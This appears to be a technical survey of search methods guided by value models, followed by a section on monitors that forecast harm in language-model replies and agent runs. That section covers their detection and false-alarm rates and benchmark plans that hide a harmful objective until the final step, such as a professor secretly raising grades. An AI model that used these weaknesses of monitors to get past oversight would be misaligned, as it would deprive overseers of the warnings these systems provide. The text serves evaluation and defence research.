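1. Selection: starting at the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of Q + c·√(log n / n_a). Q is the action's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the current node, n_a is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected actions. Untried actions go first.
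2. Expansion: the search adds a new node at the edge of the tree.
3. Evaluation: a rollout policy finishes the plan from the new node, or a learned value model scores the node directly.
4. Backup: the search adds the result to the average of every node on the path back to the root.

The evaluation stage contains an assumption about the steps beyond the tree, and the backup rule contains one about the steps inside it.

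Suppose c is 5 and the first rollout from A ends at −6. The search then tries only B and C until about round 250, because the bonus for A grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Once the search has found the ending worth 6, it chooses that ending more and more often when it visits A, so A's average climbs toward 6. A search that stops after 100 rounds recommends C, while one that runs long enough recommends A. A node's average therefore starts near the rollout policy's V_own and moves toward V_best as the search continues.

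Full rollouts are slow for language models, so in *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) scored each new node with a value model instead. PPO trains such a model alongside the policy to predict the policy's final reward from any prefix, but most developers discarded it after training. When the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, the search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than direct sampling from the same policy. Choosing the best of 50 complete texts brought little or no improvement.

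Their method also needed a forecast for nodes the search had not yet visited. The standard forecast is zero, but the value model's scores could be in the tens, so the difference from zero outweighed the bonus for neglected actions and the search hardly explored. They instead gave each new node its parent's value, which in effect assumes that an untried step will change nothing. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) addresses a related mismatch by pairing each value model with the policy that produced its training data, because V_own changes when the policy does.

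### Traps that an average hides

The right backup rule depends on what controls the next step. A maximum fits the planner's own choices, an average fits chance events such as a server crash, and a minimum fits an opponent's choices. UCT averages in all three cases and relies on the selection stage to send most visits to the choices each side would make.

Suppose a game position allows the opponent ten replies, nine that let the player win and one that makes the player lose. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the average is 0.9, but the position is worth 0 against an opponent who finds the reply that beats the player. UCT also selects the opponent's moves, favoring those with bad results for the player, so it soon finds a fatal reply that is one move away. A loss that takes several exact moves is much harder to find. If the opponent needs three exact moves and has 30 legal ones each time,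 a random rollout plays all three about once in 27,000 tries, and the average doesn't reflect the loss until one does.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied such positions in chess. They define a level-k trap as a position from which the opponent has a winning strategy of depth k. A minimax search, which checks every move to a fixed depth and takes maxima and minima in turn, always finds the trap if that depth is k + 1. They gave UCT as much computation as minimax would need and compared its scores on four boards, where −1 means a guaranteed loss.

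| Trap level | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish a losing move from the move it rated highest. More computation didn't reliably help. When the researchers started UCT inside the trap and gave it ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it identified the level-3 trap but generally still scored the deeper ones above −0.15. It spent most of its effort searching too deep, with about 70 percent of its rounds going past the level-5 trap and 95 percent past the level-7 trap.

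Four boards are a small sample, but such traps are common. About 12 percent of 200 grandmaster games had a trap of level 5 or less after 47 half-moves. A companion paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), also counted "soft traps", in which a player loses a significant advantage rather than the game, and found at least one in 52 percent of 50 grandmaster games. Sudden losses of this kind are rare in Go, where players win by surrounding territory over the whole board, which helps explain why UCT succeeded there first. AlphaZero later played chess at a superhuman level with Monte Carlo tree search, but it evaluated positions with a trained network instead of random rollouts.

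Averages are also slow to correct. If a node has an average of v after m visits, the search needs m(τ − v)/(1 − τ) consecutive wins to raise it to τ. A node with 100 visits and an average of 0 needs about 233 wins to reach 0.7. In one set of artificial games, the player had an easy win on one side and the opponent had a deeply hidden win on the other. UCT needed 560 rounds when its first samples favored the correct side and 3,800 when they favored the wrong one.

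Ramanujan and colleagues warn that replacing the average with strict maxima and minima tends to be brittle. A single unlucky rollout can make a good position look lost.

### Why a stronger player can give worse rollouts

In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) tested whether a better player gives better forecasts, using MoGo, then the strongest 9×9 Go program. They compared three rollout policies: random moves, MoGo's handwritten rules, and a policy derived from values learned in self-play. With little or no randomness, the learned policy beat both others by a margin of over 90 percent.

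Inside the search, the results were very different. In games against the program GnuGo, the search used 5,000 rollouts per move and won 8.9 percent with random rollouts, 9.4 percent with the learned policy and 48.6 percent with the handwritten rules. The learned policy included some noise in these games, because identical rollouts provide no new information. Gelly and Silver attribute the result to each policy's bias. If a policy too often reaches an outcome that good play would rarely produce, the average of its rollouts is wrong, even if each move looks sensible. The two also found that the learned policy's averages were much less accurate than those of the handwritten rules on 200 positions with known values.

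Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this explanation into a training method. They call a policy strong if its individual errors are small, and balanced if the two sides' errors cancel out on average. If one player loses 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2, the expected score shifts by 5 points in favor of the better player after 50 moves each. If both lose 0.5 points per move, they play much worse, but the expected score doesn't change, so it better predicts the result under perfect play.

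The researchers trained some policies to win and others to be balanced, and rated each both as a player and as a rollout policy. The search program played out 100 games after every legal move and chose the move with the most wins. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Policy, on a 5×5 board | Rating when it plays directly | Rating of a search that uses it |
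|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1031 |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 671 | 1107 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 |
| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 |

Training for another 80,000 games improved the policy's play but made its predictions less accurate. Silver and Tesauro suggest that this happened because the policy had become too predictable. The results were similar on a 6×6 board, though both boards are much smaller than the standard 19×19.

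Errors can't cancel in this way when a language model solves a problem alone, because no opponent makes mistakes in its favor, so rollouts from an imperfect policy always fall short of V_best on average. They still rank plans correctly if they fall equally short for every plan, which is another reason to judge a completer by its forecasts rather than its own success rate. With process advantage verifiers, too, a best-of-4 completer was more useful than a stronger best-of-32 one.

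### What a maximum does to noisy scores

Without an opponent, it also seems natural to give each plan the highest score found below it in the tree. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *W2S-AlignTree*, a tree search that uses scores from small language models to steer a large one. They argue that the search needs to find the single best text, whereas averaging is meant for adversarial games. On summaries, the method raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1.89 to 2.19, although this gain reflects the whole method, not just the use of the highest score.

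Taking the maximum is correct if the scores are exact. If they contain random errors, it tends to pick a candidate whose score is too high. If all candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking of 10 candidates appears 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, on average, and the best-looking of 100 appears 2.51 standard deviations better. Taking the minimum makes the worst-looking candidate appear worse than it is by the same amounts.

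This bias distorts comparisons between plans because it grows with the number of candidates the search has examined. Suppose every ending of one plan has a true value of 0.9 and every ending of another has a true value of 0, in units of the scoring error. If the search scores 10 endings of the first plan and 100 of the second, the highest score averages 2.44 for the first and 2.51 for the second. The worse plan looks slightly better only because the search scored more of its endings. Averaging each plan's scores would rank the two correctly almost every time, but it would also hide a single excellent ending among many poor ones. An average is therefore safer when the scorer is noisy, although a maximum works best when the scorer is accurate.

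### Optimistic bounds

A* (pronounced "A star"), a widely used route-finding algorithm, scores a partial route by adding the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate, such as the straight-line distance to the destination, is never longer than the shortest remaining route. In terms of rewards, each prefix's score is by design never below its V_best.

The search always opens the prefix with the highest bound and stops when a finished plan scores at least as high as every remaining bound. It can't miss the best plan, because any unopened prefix of that plan has a bound at least as high as the plan's score. If the bounds in the small tree are exact, the search opens A, finds a plan that scores 6 and stops, because no plan starting with C can score above 5 and none starting with B can score above 4. If every prefix has a loose bound of 10, the search has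 to open all three.

The guarantee applies to the plan with the best possible outcome, even if the agent is unlikely to follow it. In the earlier case where A reaches 6 only once in a million attempts, A's bound is still 6, so the search opens it first. The search may spend most of its time on such plans, and the plan it returns is useful only if the agent can be made to follow it.

Hariri and colleagues point out that pruning is safe only if every possible completion of a rejected prefix would fail. The grammar masks in the previous section meet this condition. Learned scorers don't guarantee it, because a value model can give a low score to a prefix that leads to the only correct answer.

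### Wider search with a learned scorer

More search should help if the scorer is good. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of scorer: a value model that predicts whether a prefix will reach the correct answer, and a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

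The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling. The model is DeepSeekMath, and the problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels.

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
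| Value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Guidance helped when the search returned one solution and hurt when it returned 32, especially on hard problems. When the scorer and the model had not trained on level-5 problems, the value model's loss at that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The comparison favors beam search, which generated eight candidate steps for every step it kept and so produced far more text for the same number of finished solutions.

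To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate prefix up to 16 times and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with the value model, the search had valid prefixes at some step but deleted all of them. This is a scoring error rather than just a disagreement between V_own and V_best, because none of the prefixes kept at that step led to a correct answer in any sampled completion. These errors were most frequent when few candidates were valid. Generating more candidates for the same number of beams did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

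Part of the loss would probably remain even with perfect forecasts. Suppose one prefix depends on a claim that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and all of its continuations succeed if the claim is true and fail if it is false. Each continuation of a second prefix succeeds 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. A search that returns two solutions and ranks prefixes by their chance of success takes both from the first prefix, and solves the problem 50 percent of the time. Taking one from each would solve it 70 percent of the time. Hariri and colleagues note that when a search returns several solutions, the value of extending a prefix depends on which solutions the search already has, and that scoring each prefix separately ignores this.

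Coverage also doesn't measure what a user with no answer key receives. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) is a useful second test because it compares tree search with best-of-N, in which a reward model picks one complete solution. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the matching process reward model, tree search did not beat best-of-N and used more computation. Monte Carlo tree search and beam search did best among the tree methods. The test covered only 23 problems, but the paper, like the larger study, attributes tree search's weak results to step scores that were poor estimates of a prefix's value and became less reliable as solutions got longer. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores only complete solutions.

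### How wide is too wide

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, attribute the harm from wide beams to the bias of the maximum. They derive a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the average lead of correct paths over incorrect ones and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors.

A rough calculation explains the exponential. If scoring errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors is about σ√(2 log n) when n is large. On average, a single correct path with a lead of Δ stays ahead of n incorrect ones if Δ is larger than this, so n has to be below about exp(Δ²/2σ²). That allows about 7 incorrect paths if the lead is 2σ and about 90 if it is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore makes a much wider search worthwhile. The calculation assumes that widening the search mostly adds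 incorrect paths, which is more realistic for hard problems than for easy ones.

Their experiments used three 7-billion-parameter models and 5,975 questions from ten domains. Beam search brought no benefit at any width when it used perplexity as the score, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. With a process reward model, it kept improving up to widths at the upper end of the tested range. Tree search with language models can therefore help, and beam search with process advantage verifiers did beat choosing among complete answers. But a width that works with one scorer can make results worse with another.

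### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to rely less on the ranking. Instead of always keeping the prefixes with the highest scores, Yu and colleagues drew them at random, with better odds for higher scores. They measured how often a selection step kept at least one valid prefix when one was available. Random selection raised this rate by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, and by up to 11.8 points on problems of a difficulty missing from the training data. More randomness helped on the hard problems, where the scores were least reliable.

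They also finished each prefix once and scored the complete solution with the same value model. Using that score alone raised selection accuracy by 1.7 to 6.0 points, and on all four problem sets it worked better than combining the two scores. A single rollout is a very noisy estimate, so the result suggests that the value model is poor at predicting how a prefix will turn out. Neither experiment measured how many more problems the complete search would solve.

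A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), trained a value model to return a range of plausible values instead of one number. The range is wide for prefixes unlike those in the model's training data. The search draws one plausible value for each candidate prefix, keeps the prefix with the highest value, and repeats the draw until it has enough different prefixes. This extends Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. The search therefore sometimes keeps a prefix with a mediocre average but a wide range, which ordinary beam search would always discard.

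| Method, coverage on GSM8K (%) | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Beam search, ordinary value model | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Beam search, uncertainty-aware | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

The new method removed most of the loss at 16 solutions, but it only matched repeated sampling, which needs no value model and generates much less text. With a single solution, it did worse than ordinary beam search because there was no second attempt to make up for a risky choice. Its advantage was clearest at 8 solutions.

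*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that as solutions get longer, noise makes it increasingly likely that a prefix that cannot succeed will receive a very high score. The paper proposes a more cautious method, maximin search, which chooses so that the result is as good as possible under the most damaging of a set of plausible scoring errors. The method needs no new training. It improved on ordinary search with the same process reward models by 17 to 35 percent on average, and beat the other methods tested in 14 of 16 settings.

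In this method, the worst case is the worst mistake the scorer could make, not the worst way a plan could end. So a plan with a small chance of destroying the customer records can still rank first if the scorer has estimated that chance correctly.

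## Monitors that forecast harm from the first steps

A tree search can abandon a bad plan without causing harm because it only compares possibilities. A monitor watches a system that talks to users and executes commands, so it has to raise an alarm while someone can still prevent the damage.

### Detection and forecasting

A detector checks whether the steps so far already contain harm, while a forecaster estimates whether later steps will. Suppose the database agent tries to delete the old records at step 12, before anyone has checked the new copy. A detector that reads each command before it runs can raise an alarm at step 12, but a forecaster may raise one at step 8, when the agent skips its usual row count.

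The detector needs no assumptions about the rest of the run because the deletion command is already in the log, but the forecaster does need them. Even a perfect forecaster will often look wrong. If 30 percent of the runs that skip the count end in lost records, an alarm at step 8 is false 70 percent of the time.

A forecaster's detection rate therefore means little by itself. Its users also need to know the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless runs it flags), how early it warns them, and how much useful work its interventions prevent.

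### A "worst case" with only one continuation

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, developed BRT-ALIGN, a monitor for text. The first three letters stand for "backward reachable tube", the control-theory name for all the states from which a system will end up in failure. After each token, a small neural network reads the language model's internal activations for that token and predicts the value of the prefix:

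V(prefix) = the minimum, over all remaining steps, of 0.5 − c(text up to that step)

Here c is the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The monitor raises an alarm when V is zero or less, meaning that c will be above 0.5 at some point in the reply.

Karnik and Bansal define V under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token, so each prefix has exactly one continuation. They describe V as an estimate of the worst-case evolution of a reply, but the minimum picks out the most offensive moment in that one continuation rather than the most offensive of many possible continuations. V is therefore an own-policy value for a model that never samples.

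The difference matters when the model samples. Suppose its next word leads to a polite reply with probability 0.6 and to an insult with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding always produces the polite reply, so a perfect BRT-ALIGN monitor raises no alarm, even though the model would insult four users in ten under ordinary sampling. A monitor that averaged over continuations would report the 40 percent risk, and one that used the true worst case would raise an alarm.

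The researchers trained two versions of the network. For the first, they passed the minimum backward through the reply, one token at a time. For the second, they labeled every prefix with the classifier's score for the finished reply. With Llama 2 7B as the language model, the first version flagged 98.5 percent of the offensive replies and 25.0 percent of the inoffensive ones, and the second flagged 96.0 percent and 16.1 percent. Of two older monitors, one flagged nearly every reply and the other almost none, so neither was useful in this test.

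The first version also raised its alarms sooner, after an average of 7 to 12 tokens, depending on the language model, compared with 10 to 29 for the second. Karnik and Bansal report that it gave an average of 7 to 10 tokens of warning, about the length of a phrase. That is enough time for software to stop or redirect the reply, but far too little for a person to step in. When they used the value to adjust the model's activations, 54 to 85 percent of the replies that would have been offensive became inoffensive.

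False alarms would be common in practice. Llama 2 gave offensive replies to about 14 percent of the prompts in one test set. At that rate, only 39 percent of the first version's alarms would be correct. The monitor forecasts only offensive language, so polite instructions for poisoning someone could pass as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the method needs a broader measure of harm.

### Classifiers that score a reply as it streams

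Other monitors for text read the words themselves. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, are two models that check a chatbot's prompts and replies. The second model scores the reply after every token, and the system stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic trained both models on synthetic examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

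The output classifier learns to predict, from each prefix, whether the complete reply is harmful. Every prefix of a harmful reply therefore counts as harmful in training, even a friendly opening sentence. As in PARGS, the guided decoding method, scoring a prefix this way means assuming that the reply will continue as replies with that opening did in the training data.

Such a score forecasts harm at the rate found in the training data, which can differ from the rate in real traffic. Suppose an opening appears in 50 percent of harmful replies and 5 percent of harmless ones. If half the training replies are harmful, a training reply with that opening has a 91 percent chance of being harmful. If one real reply in a thousand is harmful, the chance for a real reply with the same opening is 1 percent. The developer has to compensate for this difference by using real conversations to choose the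 alarm threshold.

In Anthropic's automated tests, the two classifiers together cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. These figures don't measure how early the system recognizes harm. A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates the reply together with the conversation, because a reply can look harmless by itself.

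Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, includes a streaming version whose training labels mark harm that is already present. To find the first unsafe token in a training reply, the team completed its prefixes several times and checked how many of the completed replies were unsafe. Those rollouts alone would give a forecast, but the team also asked a language model to judge whether the prefix was already unsafe, ignoring what might follow, and labeled a token unsafe only if both methods agreed. The classifier therefore learns to stop a reply when harm appears, which avoids many false alarms but gives little or no warning.

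### Learning an agent's habits from past runs

An agent's actions are easier to summarize than free text, because a few facts about its situation may be enough to judge the risk. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. At each moment, the monitor records only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these three yes-or-no answers is a state.

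The monitor then learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It does this by counting how often each state followed each other state in past runs. It uses the chain to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state onward, and raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold θ. This is an own-policy value because it assumes the agent will behave as it did on average in the past.

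Wang and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules. They learned each chain from 30 runs of a scenario. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand.

| Threshold θ | Warning time in the seven scenarios (seconds) | False-alarm rate on safe drives |
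|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the monitor also flagged every safe drive, so it doesn't help distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

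Intervening had drawbacks in simulated household tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the monitor either stopped it or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

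At the strictest setting, at least 87 percent of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task, so some of the gain in safety comes from the agent doing less. If the monitor had stopped runs at random until only 10.4 percent of tasks were completed, about 7.1 percent of runs would still have been unsafe, assuming that random stops reduce both figures equally. With the forecast, only 2.6 percent were unsafe, so it does help. At θ = 0.3 the advantage is small, with 29.2 percent of runs unsafe compared with 33.5 percent for random stopping.

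Warning the agent preserved much more of its work than stopping it at the same threshold, but left five times as many unsafe runs. A warning relies on the agent to correct itself, whereas stopping it is a very simple fallback policy.

Thirty runs is also a small sample for estimating a probability. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the true value, with 95 percent confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving tests and 530 to about 100,000 in the household tests. They present their results as evidence that the monitor can be useful without such a guarantee.

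### How the horizon drives the forecast

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar chain to office agents. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use these facts to assign each state one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run becomes violated when the agent has read sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email.

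The researchers report that every agent in their model will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. That result depends almost entirely on the horizon. From the critical level, the chance of a violation is about 7 percent at each step, and the published five-step figure of 29.5 percent implies the following longer forecasts:

| Horizon in steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
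| Chance of a violation | 7% | 29.5% | 50% | 83% | 97% | 100% |

The figure is 100 percent because a run can never leave the violated level and the chain has no level for finishing the job, so any small risk that repeats forever becomes a certainty. If the agent also had a 12 percent chance of finishing safely at each step, the eventual chance of a violation would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or about 37 percent. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and that the relevant horizon is the expected length of the task. Their runs averaged 8.3 steps and never exceeded 25.

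The horizon also determines what counts as too late. A level counts as a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85 percent. At the critical level, the chance is far below 85 percent within five steps but would exceed it within 28.

The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk passes the threshold for that kind. On 72 test runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet, it flagged 94.7 percent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. It also flagged 11.8 percent of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6 percent of the violations and 38.2 percent of the safe runs.

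These are good numbers, but most of the information in them comes from the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every run of the first two kinds before the agent has done anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 percent) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 percent). This matches the monitor's performance, although these figures cover all 357 runs, not only the test set. The experiment shows that some jobs are riskier than others, but it hardly tests whether the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a safe run of the same job.

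The definition of a violation also inflates the figures in the first row. The rules check whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that an agent would still count as a violator if it removed all personal details before writing to a client.

### Final outcomes as labels for prefixes

A Markov chain needs an expert to choose the facts that define a state. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the relevant patterns from logs of whole runs, labeled only as successes or failures. It turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, the result and similar details, then sorts the records into 16 or 32 kinds of event. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the events and updates the risk estimate after each one.

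In a failed run of length T, the prefix ending at step t is labeled 1 if T − t is at most the horizon H. All other prefixes are labeled 0, including the early prefixes of failed runs. With no limit on H, every prefix of a failed run is labeled 1. Each label reflects only the continuation that actually happened, so the network estimates an own-policy value averaged over the agents in the logs.

The monitor raises an alarm when a run's risk score reaches a set threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers take the highest risk score from each successful run and pick a value that about 90 percent of those runs never reach. In one customer-service case, the agent kept repeating repairs to a phone that could not send picture messages. The monitor raised its alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

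The table compares the shortest horizon with the unlimited one. Warning time is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs. Failed runs that the monitor missed count as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Warning time | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| WebArena | no limit | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
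| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| τ²-Bench | no limit | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| SkillsBench | no limit | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| TerminalBench | no limit | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

A short horizon trains the network not to warn until a run is nearly over, even if the run went wrong long before. An unlimited horizon produces much earlier warnings, but it also labels the first step of a failed run 1, even though nothing may have gone wrong yet. The network can then do well by recognizing hard tasks, which is possible here because every test task also appears in the training data.

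The detection rate alone can be misleading in such a comparison. A simple anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but its average warning time on those three was only 4 to 8 percent of the run.

PrefixGuard forecasts whether an agent will fail its task, not whether it will cause harm. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs from a simulated shop against five of the shop's rules, such as refunding only to permitted accounts, and found that 21 broke at least one. When a monitor is trained on task success and failure, those 21 runs count as good examples.

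### Stopping only when confident

Sometimes the first steps give little evidence about the outcome, and a monitor should then wait. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduced Precog-RM, which is built around this idea. Precog-RM turns each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines these lists into one point for the whole prefix. It compares this point with the average points for earlier successes and earlier failures at the same task. The closer the prefix is to the successes, the higher its predicted chance of success.

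The monitor stops a run if the predicted chance of success is above θ or below 1 − θ, and otherwise lets it continue. The forecast again assumes that the agent will continue as in past runs, but those runs all come from the same task, so the monitor can't forecast accurately just by recognizing an easy task.

With θ = 0.9, the monitor stopped 45 percent of the runs on τ²-Bench and 37 percent on a function-calling benchmark. Its predictions for these runs were correct 84 and 90 percent of the time, and stopping them saved 20 and 16 percent of all steps. With θ = 0.8, the savings roughly doubled, but accuracy fell to 74 and 77 percent. In three of these four cases, the monitor was right less often than its threshold implies, so its confidence was somewhat too high. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, its predictions were close to chance. It stopped only 25 percent of those runs at θ = 0.8, compared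 with 69 and 56 percent on the other two benchmarks.

Gill and colleagues used the monitor to save computation while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for customer service. The training method, GRPO, runs each task several times and rewards each run according to how it compares with the others. When the monitor stopped a run, the training program used the predicted outcome as that run's reward.

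| Setting | Computation saved | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 35.0% |
| θ = 0.8, 4 of 16 runs always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| θ = 0.8, any run can stop | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| θ = 0.7, any run can stop | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The untrained model solved 20.8 percent, so the last setting lost almost half the benefit of training. The last two settings also started with an advantage, because they used examples that another model had already produced. Differences of about three points are within the variation between training runs.

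### Plans cut off before the first wrong step

None of these tests shows whether a monitor can recognize a harmful plan while every step so far looks acceptable. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote two plans for each task, one honest and one with a hidden objective that becomes obvious only near the end. The researchers cut off the harmful plan just before its first openly unethical step.

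In one example, a professor has to make grading consistent in a course with several teaching assistants. The plan introduces a shared rubric, practice sessions, comment templates and spot checks, and then gives the professor a final review of all grades. The prefix shown to the monitor ends there. In the next step, the professor uses the review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models flagged the prefix.

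The main measure is the F1 score for the harmful class. Precision is the share of flagged prefixes that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful prefixes that the monitor flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Monitor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the plans | 0.852 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
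| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Three Qwen3Guard models | 0.175 to 0.261 |

A monitor that flags every prefix gets a higher F1 score than GPT-4o and all three guard models. Half the prefixes are harmful, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. Two small models in the study scored almost exactly the same. One of them, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, missed practically no harmful prefixes in four of the five domains, but its alarms there were no more reliable than chance.

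This can happen because F1 doesn't count harmless prefixes that are correctly left unflagged. A guard model with no false alarms would score between 0.175 and 0.261 if it caught 10 to 15 percent of the harmful prefixes. It would classify 55 to 58 percent of all prefixes correctly, compared with 50 percent for the monitor that flags everything. The guard models are still poor forecasters, but their scores don't show that they are worse than flagging everything. The 0.667 score for flagging everything also depends on having equal numbers of harmful and harmless prefixes. If 8 percent of prefixes were harmful, it would be only 0.148.

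For a second test, the researchers used that 8 percent, an estimate of how often users send malicious requests, as the closest available stand-in for how often agents misbehave. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores but make very different errors at this rate. The published error rates imply that among 1,000 prefixes, 80 of them harmful, Gemma would flag 69 harmful prefixes and about 129 harmless ones. GPT-5.4 would flag no harmless prefixes, but it would catch only 55 harmful ones and miss 25. If only 1 percent of prefixes were harmful, about 6 percent of Gemma's alarms would be correct. No model in the main comparison kept misses to 25 percent while making at least 70 percent of its alarms correct.

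Letting a model reason before it answered usually lowered its F1. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.796 to 0.588, and the 8-billion-parameter one from 0.727 to 0.627. The 30-billion model got worse at detecting harm, missing 52 percent of the harmful prefixes instead of 27 percent, and its alarms became no more reliable. The 8-billion model mostly just raised fewer alarms. It missed 45 percent instead of 32 percent, but at the 8 percent rate the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 45 to 83 percent. The smallest Qwen3 model fell from 0.667 to 0.585, but flagging every prefix would also score 0.667, so it had shown little skill even without reasoning.

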